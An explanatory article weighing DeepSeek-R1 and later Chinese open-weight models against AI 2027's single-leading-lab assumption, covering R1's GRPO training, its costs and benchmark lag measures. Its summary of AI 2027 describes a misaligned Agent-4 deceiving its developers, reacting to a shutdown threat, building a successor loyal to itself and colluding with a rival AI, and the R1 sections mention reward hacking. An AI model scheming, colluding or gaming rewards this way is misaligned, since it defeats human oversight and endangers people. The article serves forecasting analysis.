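# DeepSeek-R1, Chinese open models and the single leading laboratory in AI 2027

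## What AI 2027 assumes about the leading laboratory

*AI 2027* is a forecast, in the form of a story, of how artificial intelligence might develop over the rest of the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In the story, one US company automates its own research, pulls ahead of its competitors, and by the end of 2027 has AI that is better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released DeepSeek-R1, a model that came close to the best US models of the day and that anyone could download. Other Chinese companies have since released strong models that can also be downloaded. Some readers conclude that no single laboratory is going to pull ahead, and that the story is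 therefore wrong on an essential point. Whether this follows depends on what *AI 2027* assumes about the leading laboratory, which it does not state in any one place.

### Some basic terms

A language model is a very large artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by giving it text and adjusting the numbers until it predicts well what comes next. In *AI 2027*'s example, it should predict "you" after "Pleased to meet". Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have also trained on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, by reinforcing its correct attempts. It writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it much better at hard problems. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1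 are both reasoning models.

A model's weights are its adjustable numbers, stored in a file that can run to several terabytes. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The leading US companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Many writers call these models "open-source".

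Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and test new ideas. For a training run, it can be measured as the number of individual additions and multiplications. *AI 2027* puts the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and the figure for its fictional leader's public model of late 2025 at 10²⁷, fifty times as many. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date. A follower's lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level.

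### The story and the gaps in it

The leading laboratory in AI 2027 is OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor is DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented both to avoid singling out a real company, and they explain that DeepCent stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others with strong projects. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its work on algorithms goes 50% faster than it would without AI help. This advantage grows as its models take over the coding in March 2027 and become better than any human at AI research as a whole by September. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of one of these models, Agent-2. The September model, Agent-4, is misaligned, which means it pursues goals its developers did not intend. When evidence of this leaks, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it.

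The two endings branch from that vote. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, and the two AIs reach an agreement at the expense of both governments. They jointly design Consensus-1, which replaces them both and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, finds proof of its deception and shuts it down. The US president then has the five trailing US companies close their projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain loses its lead while it retrains, then regains it and builds an aligned AI. That AI bargains with DeepCent's misaligned one and gets the larger share of everything.

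These dates were earlier than the forecasters' own medians, although 2027 was their single most likely year. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

For the present question the useful thing about the story is that it puts figures on how far behind everybody else is:

| Time in the story | Who is following OpenBrain | How far behind |
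|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Other US companies | 3 to 9 months |
| Mid-2026 | DeepCent | About 6 months |
| July 2027 | Other US companies | Approaching the coding AI that OpenBrain had in January, so about 6 months |
| August to October 2027 | DeepCent, building on the stolen Agent-2 | 2 months |
| November 2027, race ending | DeepCent | 3 months |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | DeepCent | About level |

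Many readers thought this underrated China. The AI Futures Project replied that China would lag by 3 to 6 months through 2028, mainly because it is short of compute. That range is best read as approximate, since the scenario gives a lag of two months in August 2027. None of the lags given for DeepCent is longer than about half a year.

### Three claims

What people bring R1 as evidence against is the idea that one AI project gets far enough ahead that no other project's AI can check it. It is convenient to call this the single-leading-lab assumption. The authors never state it under this name, and they do not list it as a premise either. It has to come out of the plot, and what comes out is three claims that could be true or false separately:

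Claim A: One project is ahead of all the others when AI takes over AI research.

Claim B: Once AI does the research, that lead becomes decisive, even if it is only a few months long.

Claim C is that the remaining rivals cannot check the leader because the leader has absorbed them, their own AI is misaligned, or nobody trusts them.

A lead of only one month would satisfy Claim A. It is also the claim that AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has been most willing to vary. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several US companies were competing for first place at the beginning of 2026, whereas the original story had only one. In the new story, two US competitors are a month behind OpenBrain, DeepCent is more than six months behind, and events take a very different course. But the new story also changes how Agent-4 reacts to the threat of a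 shutdown, so the difference cannot be attributed to the closer race alone.

The argument depends mostly on claim B. The summary of *AI 2027* says that once AI systems are automating AI research, "a few months time will translate to a huge capabilities gap", and that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines the United States on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, and compares China's position to that of a country without nuclear weapons whose enemy is about to have them. Claim B follows from how much AI speeds up research. In the scenario, by August 2027 AI multiplies the pace of OpenBrain's research by 25 and that of DeepCent's by 10, so both get much more research done in a month than they used to, and OpenBrain gets more done than DeepCent.

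Claim C is easy to overlook, but AI 2027 states it quite explicitly.

 

Claim C is easy to overlook, although both endings depend on it. DeepCent's AI is always strong enough to matter. In the race ending, the two AIs make their deal to avoid fighting each other. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's AI multiplies research speed by 200 and DeepCent's by 150 in February 2028, and DeepCent's AI still gets a share of the resources of space. US diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent's AI is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can see the weights, but the Chinese leadership suspects a trick and refuses. The leader therefore faces a rival that can extract concessions, but none that would use that strength to protect people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises roughly this assumption in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), objecting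 that the story has the leading AI's powers grow rapidly while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are.

Of AI 2027's authors, Alexander comes closest to stating the whole assumption, in a passage about open models in Astral Codex Ten. He writes that in the scenario the leading companies are "a year or two ahead" of the best open-source AI, and that the jump from human level to superintelligence also takes a year or two. When the leaders pass the human level, the open models are therefore only somewhat better than the best AI of 2025, and they "aren't an effective check" on what follows. He says these are his own opinions, which the rest of the team may not share. They are also slightly at odds with the story, where by early 2026 an open-weight model has matched the public model that OpenBrain was offering in late 2025.

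### Why Chinese models are an awkward test

AI 2027 was published after R1 and takes it into account. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare R1 with o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. They think the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had been working on o1 for some time and presumably had something about as good as R1 in-house a few months before the launch. The scenario puts DeepCent six months behind in mid-2026, so a Chinese model that trails the frontier by a few months matches its prediction and is not by itself evidence against it.

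In November 2026, Abu Baker (2026) wrote in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that AI 2027 had Chinese models one to three months behind and that this was proving false because the real gap was larger. Another user, StanislavKrym, pointed out that the scenario puts the gap at six months in mid-2026 and at two months only after the theft. StanislavKrym also compared actual models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The first model to exceed that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, exactly six months earlier. Abu Baker accepted the correction but maintained that US companies had time for a short pause.

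This close match is only limited evidence for the prediction, because it rests on one model and one index, and real events have not kept to the scenario's timeline. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The prediction would fail if a Chinese project reached the frontier without stolen weights, or if Chinese projects lagged by well over a year.

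The figure for open models is easier to challenge. If the best open-weight models are about six months behind, Alexander's "year or two" is too long, and his reason for dismissing them as a check is somewhat weaker. How much weaker depends on how fast the leaders progress once AI does their research.

### Where the predictions part

The right-hand column below lists the predictions a reader has to make to conclude from R1 and its successors that no laboratory will lead.

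| | *AI 2027* and its authors | No single leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Before AI research is automated** | | |
| Best Chinese models | About 6 months behind, less after a theft | A few months behind, with the gap steady or closing |
| Best open-weight models | A year or two behind, according to Alexander | A few months behind |
| US competitors | 3 to 9 months behind one leader | Several companies take turns in front |
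| **After AI research is automated** | | |
| Lag in time | A few months, and for China more likely to lengthen than shorten | A few months or less, as methods keep spreading |
| Difference in capability | Very large, even when the lag is short | Small enough that the follower's AI still counts |
| What the second-best AI does | Bargains on its own behalf | Helps people to detect, deter or resist the leader's AI |

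The two columns are nearly the same on Chinese models before automation, which raises the same difficulty as before. They differ more on open-weight models and on US competitors, and evidence about those two bears on claim A. Claims B and C belong to the lower half of the table. A reader can accept every figure in the upper half of the left-hand column and still reject claim B. Someone who thinks three US companies are about level, which counts against claim A, can still expect whichever of them automates its research first to pull well ahead of the others.

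Whether the lag between leading AI companies stays short depends on why it is short today and whether those causes will persist. The AI Futures Project thinks the big companies in the United States and China are within about a year of each other largely because their methods leak. Companies learn one another's methods from published papers, from using each other's models and from hiring each other's staff. In the scenario, both governments tighten security as the stakes rise, though the project doubts that leaks would stop altogether by 2027 or 2028. Human ingenuity also keeps the lag short. *AI 2027* cites DeepSeek's V3, the model that came before R1, as a case where brilliant researchers made up for a lack of compute, but adds that this no longer helps by December 2027, because AI does all the research on both sides. A critic who uses DeepSeek as a precedent has to explain why that argument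 is wrong.

Evidence on the lower half may come soon. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect that sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down, a company will have AIs so good at research that it would rather lose all its human research staff than lose the AIs.

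## The DeepSeek-R1 release: method, results and cost

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The Hangzhou company had grown out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023 and was little known to the public. It put the weights online with a paper on how it had trained the model, and *Nature* published a longer, peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, explains the method in enough detail for other laboratories to try it.

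### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3, a general language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. V3 contains 671 billion adjustable numbers but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes V3 much cheaper to train and run than its size would suggest. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

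To turn V3 into a reasoning model, DeepSeek gave it tens of thousands of problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and had it attempt each one many times. Every problem had an answer that a program could check. In mathematics, an attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the known one and 0 if it did not. In programming, software ran the code against a set of tests. The model earned a further reward for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to judge the attempts, because in long training runs a model tends to find and exploit that network's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

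The procedure that turns rewards into changes in the model is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and DeepSeek had introduced it in 2024. For each question the model writes a group of 16 attempts, and GRPO scores each attempt against the rest of its group. If the rewards are r₁ to r₁₆, the "advantage" of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r₁₆) ÷ (standard deviation of r₁ … r₁₆)

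Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and leave the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write the attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others. The rarer the success, the harder the push:

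| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | No signal | No signal |

The last row shows why the base model matters. If the model never solves a problem, all the rewards are equal and it learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which showed no meaningful improvement on competition mathematics. It saw substantial gains only after moving to larger models. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had built for mathematics did improve, so size is not the only factor.

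Two restraints keep the training stable. Let ρᵢ be the probability that the adjusted model would write attempt i, divided by the probability under the model that actually wrote it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The clip function holds ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once ρᵢ reaches the upper limit, making a successful attempt more likely no longer increases the objective. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. β, which DeepSeek set very low at 0.001, controls the penalty for drifting.

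Proximal policy optimization, an older and more common procedure, calculates advantages using a second network about as large as the model itself. That network has to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt, which is difficult when the model may later go back and correct itself. GRPO doesn't use a second network. In DeepSeek's own comparison, the older procedure came close to GRPO's performance after careful tuning, so GRPO's benefit is mostly that it needs less computing.

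### R1-Zero, R1 and the distilled models

DeepSeek applied this training directly to the base version of V3, for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and called the result R1-Zero. It measured performance mainly on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each question raised the score to 86.7%.

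Its answers also became much longer. As the model began re-examining its own steps, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, then spiked after about step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both length and accuracy jumped, so some of what looks like a sudden discovery may be due to the higher limit.

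R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed Chinese and English within a single answer, and it was poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore went back to the V3 base model and trained R1 in stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. These started as correct R1-Zero solutions, which human annotators and V3 rewrote in a more conversational style.
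2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. For the last 400 it added neural judges of helpfulness and harmlessness, and it stopped there because longer training with these judges led to reward hacking.

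These stages raised the AIME mathematics score only slightly, from 77.9% to 79.8%, but greatly improved performance in programming contests and ordinary use. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the general quality of models' answers, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. The friendly first-person tone of R1's reasoning comes from the rewriting in stage 1, and Guo and colleagues warn readers not to take it as a sign of human-like intelligence.

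DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from stage 3 to train six smaller models based on the open-weight Qwen and Llama models. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. The distilled version of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. At least at that size, reinforcement learning took more computing than distillation and gave a worse result.

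### Scores beside o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's published results because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
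| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| DROP | Understanding long passages | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |

R1 and o1 each lead on five of the ten benchmarks. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts six wins for o1 out of eleven because it treats DeepSeek's Codeforces rating and percentile as separate results. Epoch AI thought o1 was slightly better overall, since companies tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well.

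Problems published after training allow a fairer comparison, because older ones may have been in a model's training text. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, but acknowledges that its filter could not catch paraphrases. On the 2025 AIME, which came after R1's training, o1 was slightly ahead, solving 80% of the problems to R1's 75%. R1 scored lower than it had on the older exam, perhaps as much because the new questions were harder as because the old ones had leaked into its training text. Four days after R1's release, users comparing anonymous answers on the website Chatbot Arena ranked it level with o1 and an experimental Google model.

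Software tests are more relevant to automated AI research than mathematics tests, and R1 was weaker on them. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because checking each attempt takes a long time, and R1 improved on V3 by only a few points on Aider-Polyglot. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, beat both R1 and o1 on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 50.8.

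R1 came 34 days after the December version of o1 and about 130 days after o1-preview, the early version with which OpenAI first showed the approach in September 2024. By January, OpenAI had announced results for a successor, o3, that were well above both.

### What the three cost figures measure

In 2025 three very different sums circulated as the cost of R1:

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
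|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Chip time for V3's final training run | Earlier experiments, salaries, and everything that turned V3 into R1 |
| $294,000 | Chip time for turning V3 into R1 | V3 itself, trials on smaller models, failed approaches, salaries |
| About $1.6 billion | Servers that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer | Running costs; it is not the cost of training any one model |

DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by multiplying the 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours used to train V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the sum excludes prior research and experiments. Outside calculations support the figure, which many people doubted. Epoch AI multiplied 37 billion active parameters by 14.8 trillion tokens and by the usual 6 operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported time,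 DeepSeek's chips needed to run at only about 23% of their theoretical speed. If anything, Epoch AI found the run surprisingly expensive. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training costs and arrives at about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number. Its dollar estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing.

DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of R1's own training in the *Nature* version of the paper. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, the later training took 41,000 and preparing the examples took 5,000, for a total of $294,000 at $2 an hour. Some headlines presented this as the full cost, including CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news report, correctly adds it to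 the cost of V3, which it gives as roughly $6 million. Before rounding, the two total about $5.9 million.

Before this disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated that the reinforcement learning cost only about $1 million. It assumed 1,024 questions per step with 64 attempts at each, but DeepSeek used 32 questions and 16 attempts, or 128 times fewer attempts per step. The true cost was still about a third of the estimate, so DeepSeek's chips must have worked far less efficiently during this stage than Epoch AI supposed.

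The $1.6 billion figure comes from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, a report that the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis published on 31 January 2025. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H800. They estimated total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared these machines and used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research and training. The figure is also uncertain because OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the same report, gives it as $1.3 billion.

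Within days the press was comparing this estimate with the $5.576 million as though both measured the same thing. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* presented the $1.6 billion as the "true costs". The AI Futures Project repeated the mistake when it wrote that the "real cost" of training DeepSeek's model was probably closer to $1.6 billion than to $6 million. V3's final run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the supposed 50,000, for less than two months, and R1's reinforcement learning used 512 chips for less than twelve days.

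Patel and colleagues were right that the cost of a final training run is a poor guide to what it takes to build a laboratory that can do one. They also suspected that DeepSeek withheld the amount of computing used for R1 because it was large, but the later disclosure is evidence against this.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so V3's final run was several times cheaper. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he also guessed that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major US AI companies had. By that estimate, DeepSeek as a whole company was smaller than its US competitors, but by far less than a factor of a hundred.

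### First reactions

On 27 January 2025, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% and the company lost roughly $600 billion in value, a record for a single day. Investors worried that if a little-known company could match OpenAI with so few chips, the industry would need fewer of them. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the US App Store.

In March, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, wrote that the AI gap between the United States and China had narrowed significantly. He thought it "unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two", even with very strict export controls, as Lim (2025) reported in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.* This is compatible with the single leader in *AI 2027*, because the scenario requires a lead of only a few months.

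The LessWrong post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI* accused the AI safety community of systematically underestimating China and refusing to admit it. In the comments, its author insisted that China had "obviously caught up". A user called garrison, whose predictions the post criticised, replied that V3 and R1 were impressive but "didn't advance the absolute capabilities frontier". He added that they might have advanced the frontier of capability for a given cost, but that nobody outside the US companies knew how efficient those companies' models were.

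Amodei made the fullest case for this second view. He argued that R1 essentially replicated o1, and that V3 was the more original achievement. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of about 4 each year, so a model that matched the US models of a year earlier should cost about a quarter as much. He judged V3 somewhat worse than those models, equivalent to a further factor of 2, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. He concluded that V3 was on this trend "at best". In his view, it came close to the performance of US models 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money.

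Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. His argument also rests on numbers that outsiders cannot check, since he did not disclose exactly what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost, and the factor of 4 is his own guess. DeepSeek's advantage looks larger where both figures are public. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.8 million chip-hours with the 30.8 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had better chips, and its model performed no better than V3. Meta had released that model only five months before V3, and Amodei's trend would account for less than a factor of 2 over that period. But the gap may only mean that Meta was inefficient. The comparison shows that DeepSeek had overtaken the leading US maker of open-weight models, but not how it compared with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

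### The reading by AI 2027's authors

The AI Futures Project called R1's performance "remarkable" for its price, but said that Western models from about the same time were "probably further along the price-performance frontier", meaning that they offered more capability for the same money.

R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 but cost $2.20 per million output tokens, while o1 cost $60, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI concluded that R1 was the better model for customers who care about price.

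The claim is better supported for Google. Patel and colleagues note that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price. Gemini beat R1 on the tests for which Google gave results, but there were only three, and Patel and colleagues call the picture incomplete. So one Western model was probably ahead of R1 on price and performance, which is too little to support a claim about "Western AIs" in general.

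Price is also an imperfect guide to whether China had pulled ahead in algorithms, the AI Futures Project's question, because it includes a profit margin. Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's large markup, and both it and Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek was selling at or near cost. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek trailed the leading US laboratories by about six months in software efficiency. This is slightly shorter than Amodei's estimate of 7 to 10 months and comes from a source with less at stake. Both estimates support the project's broader conclusion that R1 was no sign of a Chinese lead in algorithms, even though one of its supporting claims, about the $1.6 billion, was wrong and another, the comparison with Western models, was only partly right.

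### A method reproduced and published

OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, which protected its lead for about four months. DeepSeek then had a model of about the same quality, and it published the method, the weights and a set of smaller models that far more people could afford to run.

OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs, which would make R1 less of an independent achievement. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it acknowledged that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. The method does not seem to depend on such copying. DeepSeek also tried it on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model from August 2024, before any version of o1 was public. After the training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-trained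 version. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method also suggested it was good enough on its own. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said that almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have taken some inspiration from R1.

So at least one important advance gave its inventor a lead of only months, which a company with fewer chips closed. This is evidence against the view that secrecy alone would protect a leading laboratory. It is weaker evidence about the next advance, because reasoning models were unusually easy to match in January 2025. Reinforcement learning was so new that, in Amodei's example, spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought enormous gains, and any company with a strong base model could afford that. He called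 this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass as companies began to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Patel and colleagues also expected that matching a leader would take longer in future. If they were right, R1 came out when followers' lag was shortest. If instead followers can generally catch up this fast, later Chinese models should have stayed as close to the leader as R1 did.

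## Public benchmarks: how many months behind

Chinese models released since R1 have stayed within months of the leader, but public measurements differ on whether the gap has narrowed. The lag at release has halved since R1 on one index and roughly doubled on another. Much of this difference comes from which tests each index includes and how scores are converted into months.

### From a score to a number of months

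Lag is usually measured from the day a leader first reached the follower's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this measure to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi scores 337 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, although neither model had changed, because the lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. The result also depends on which release date is used. Customers could already use Kimi through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, when the lag was 52 days.

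Forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If L(t) and F(t) are the leader's and the follower's scores at time t, the backward-looking lag b and the forward-looking lag f satisfy

L(t − b) = F(t) and F(t + f) = L(t)

The follower's lag equals the time it needs to reach the leader's current score if it repeats the leader's progress at the same speed, but that is a strong assumption. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi. The leaders had gained those 31 points in 93 days. In the twelve weeks before that they had gained only about 14, if Claude Fable 5 scored 323 in June, the figure Raschka uses. If Moonshot now improves as fast as the leaders did in the autumn, it will reach 368 in three months. At the leaders' summer pace it will need 31 ÷ 14 × 12 weeks, or about six months.

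A burst of progress by the leader can therefore leave the follower far behind in capability, even if the leader was at the follower's level only a few months ago. *AI 2027* describes such a burst, so DeepCent's lag of two or three months in the story doesn't indicate how soon it could catch up.

### One scale from many tests

A single benchmark makes a poor clock. On a hard one all the early models score near zero, and on an easy one all the recent models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by fitting one scale to many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which is a simple form of item response theory. Test designers use this theory to compare people who sat different exams. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

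score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α controls how sharply scores rise as capability increases.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading, to 0 on their scale and its slope to 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a hypothetical harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the predicted scores would be 3% and 65%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 62 on the harder test.

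A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce the benchmark scores with the smallest squared error. Nobody has to decide how much each benchmark should count, and two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link them. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current one covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and leaves out any model with fewer than four results.

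Epoch AI rescales the index for publication so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. A 7-point gap therefore represents about six months of progress at the present rate, compared with fourteen at the old one.

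Combining all results into one number hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Early scores can also be badly off, because every new result changes the whole fit. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, had an ECI of 134.8 in Epoch AI's October 2025 data and 140.6 in its September 2026 data, a revision equal to five months of frontier progress.

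### The record since 2023

These are the main published figures:

| Source | Followers | Period or release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023 to the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
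| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

The Chinese average is much longer than the first open-weight average, though the periods nearly coincide. One reason is that the best open-weight model was American for part of 2024. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini. The rules for catching up also differ. In the Chinese comparison, the later model must come within 1 ECI point of the earlier one. In the open-weight comparisons, the difference must only stop being statistically significant, which is easier to meet. For 2026, Epoch AI also tried a stricter rule that required the later model to score higher, and the average rose from four months to six.

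Even six months is well short of the "year or two" that Alexander gave for open-weight models. The only figure in the table that reaches a year is the Chinese maximum of 14 months, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024.

That old maximum also shows that a lag in months can mislead. DeepSeek-V2 trailed the best US model of its day by about 3 ECI points. In July 2026, Kimi K3 trailed by about 5 points, although its lag was only about five months. The capability gap had grown even though the lag had fallen by almost two thirds, because the US frontier was moving more than twice as fast. This supports Claim B insofar as it shows that a short lag and a large gap can occur together, but the gap is much smaller than the one that opens in the scenario once AI does the research.

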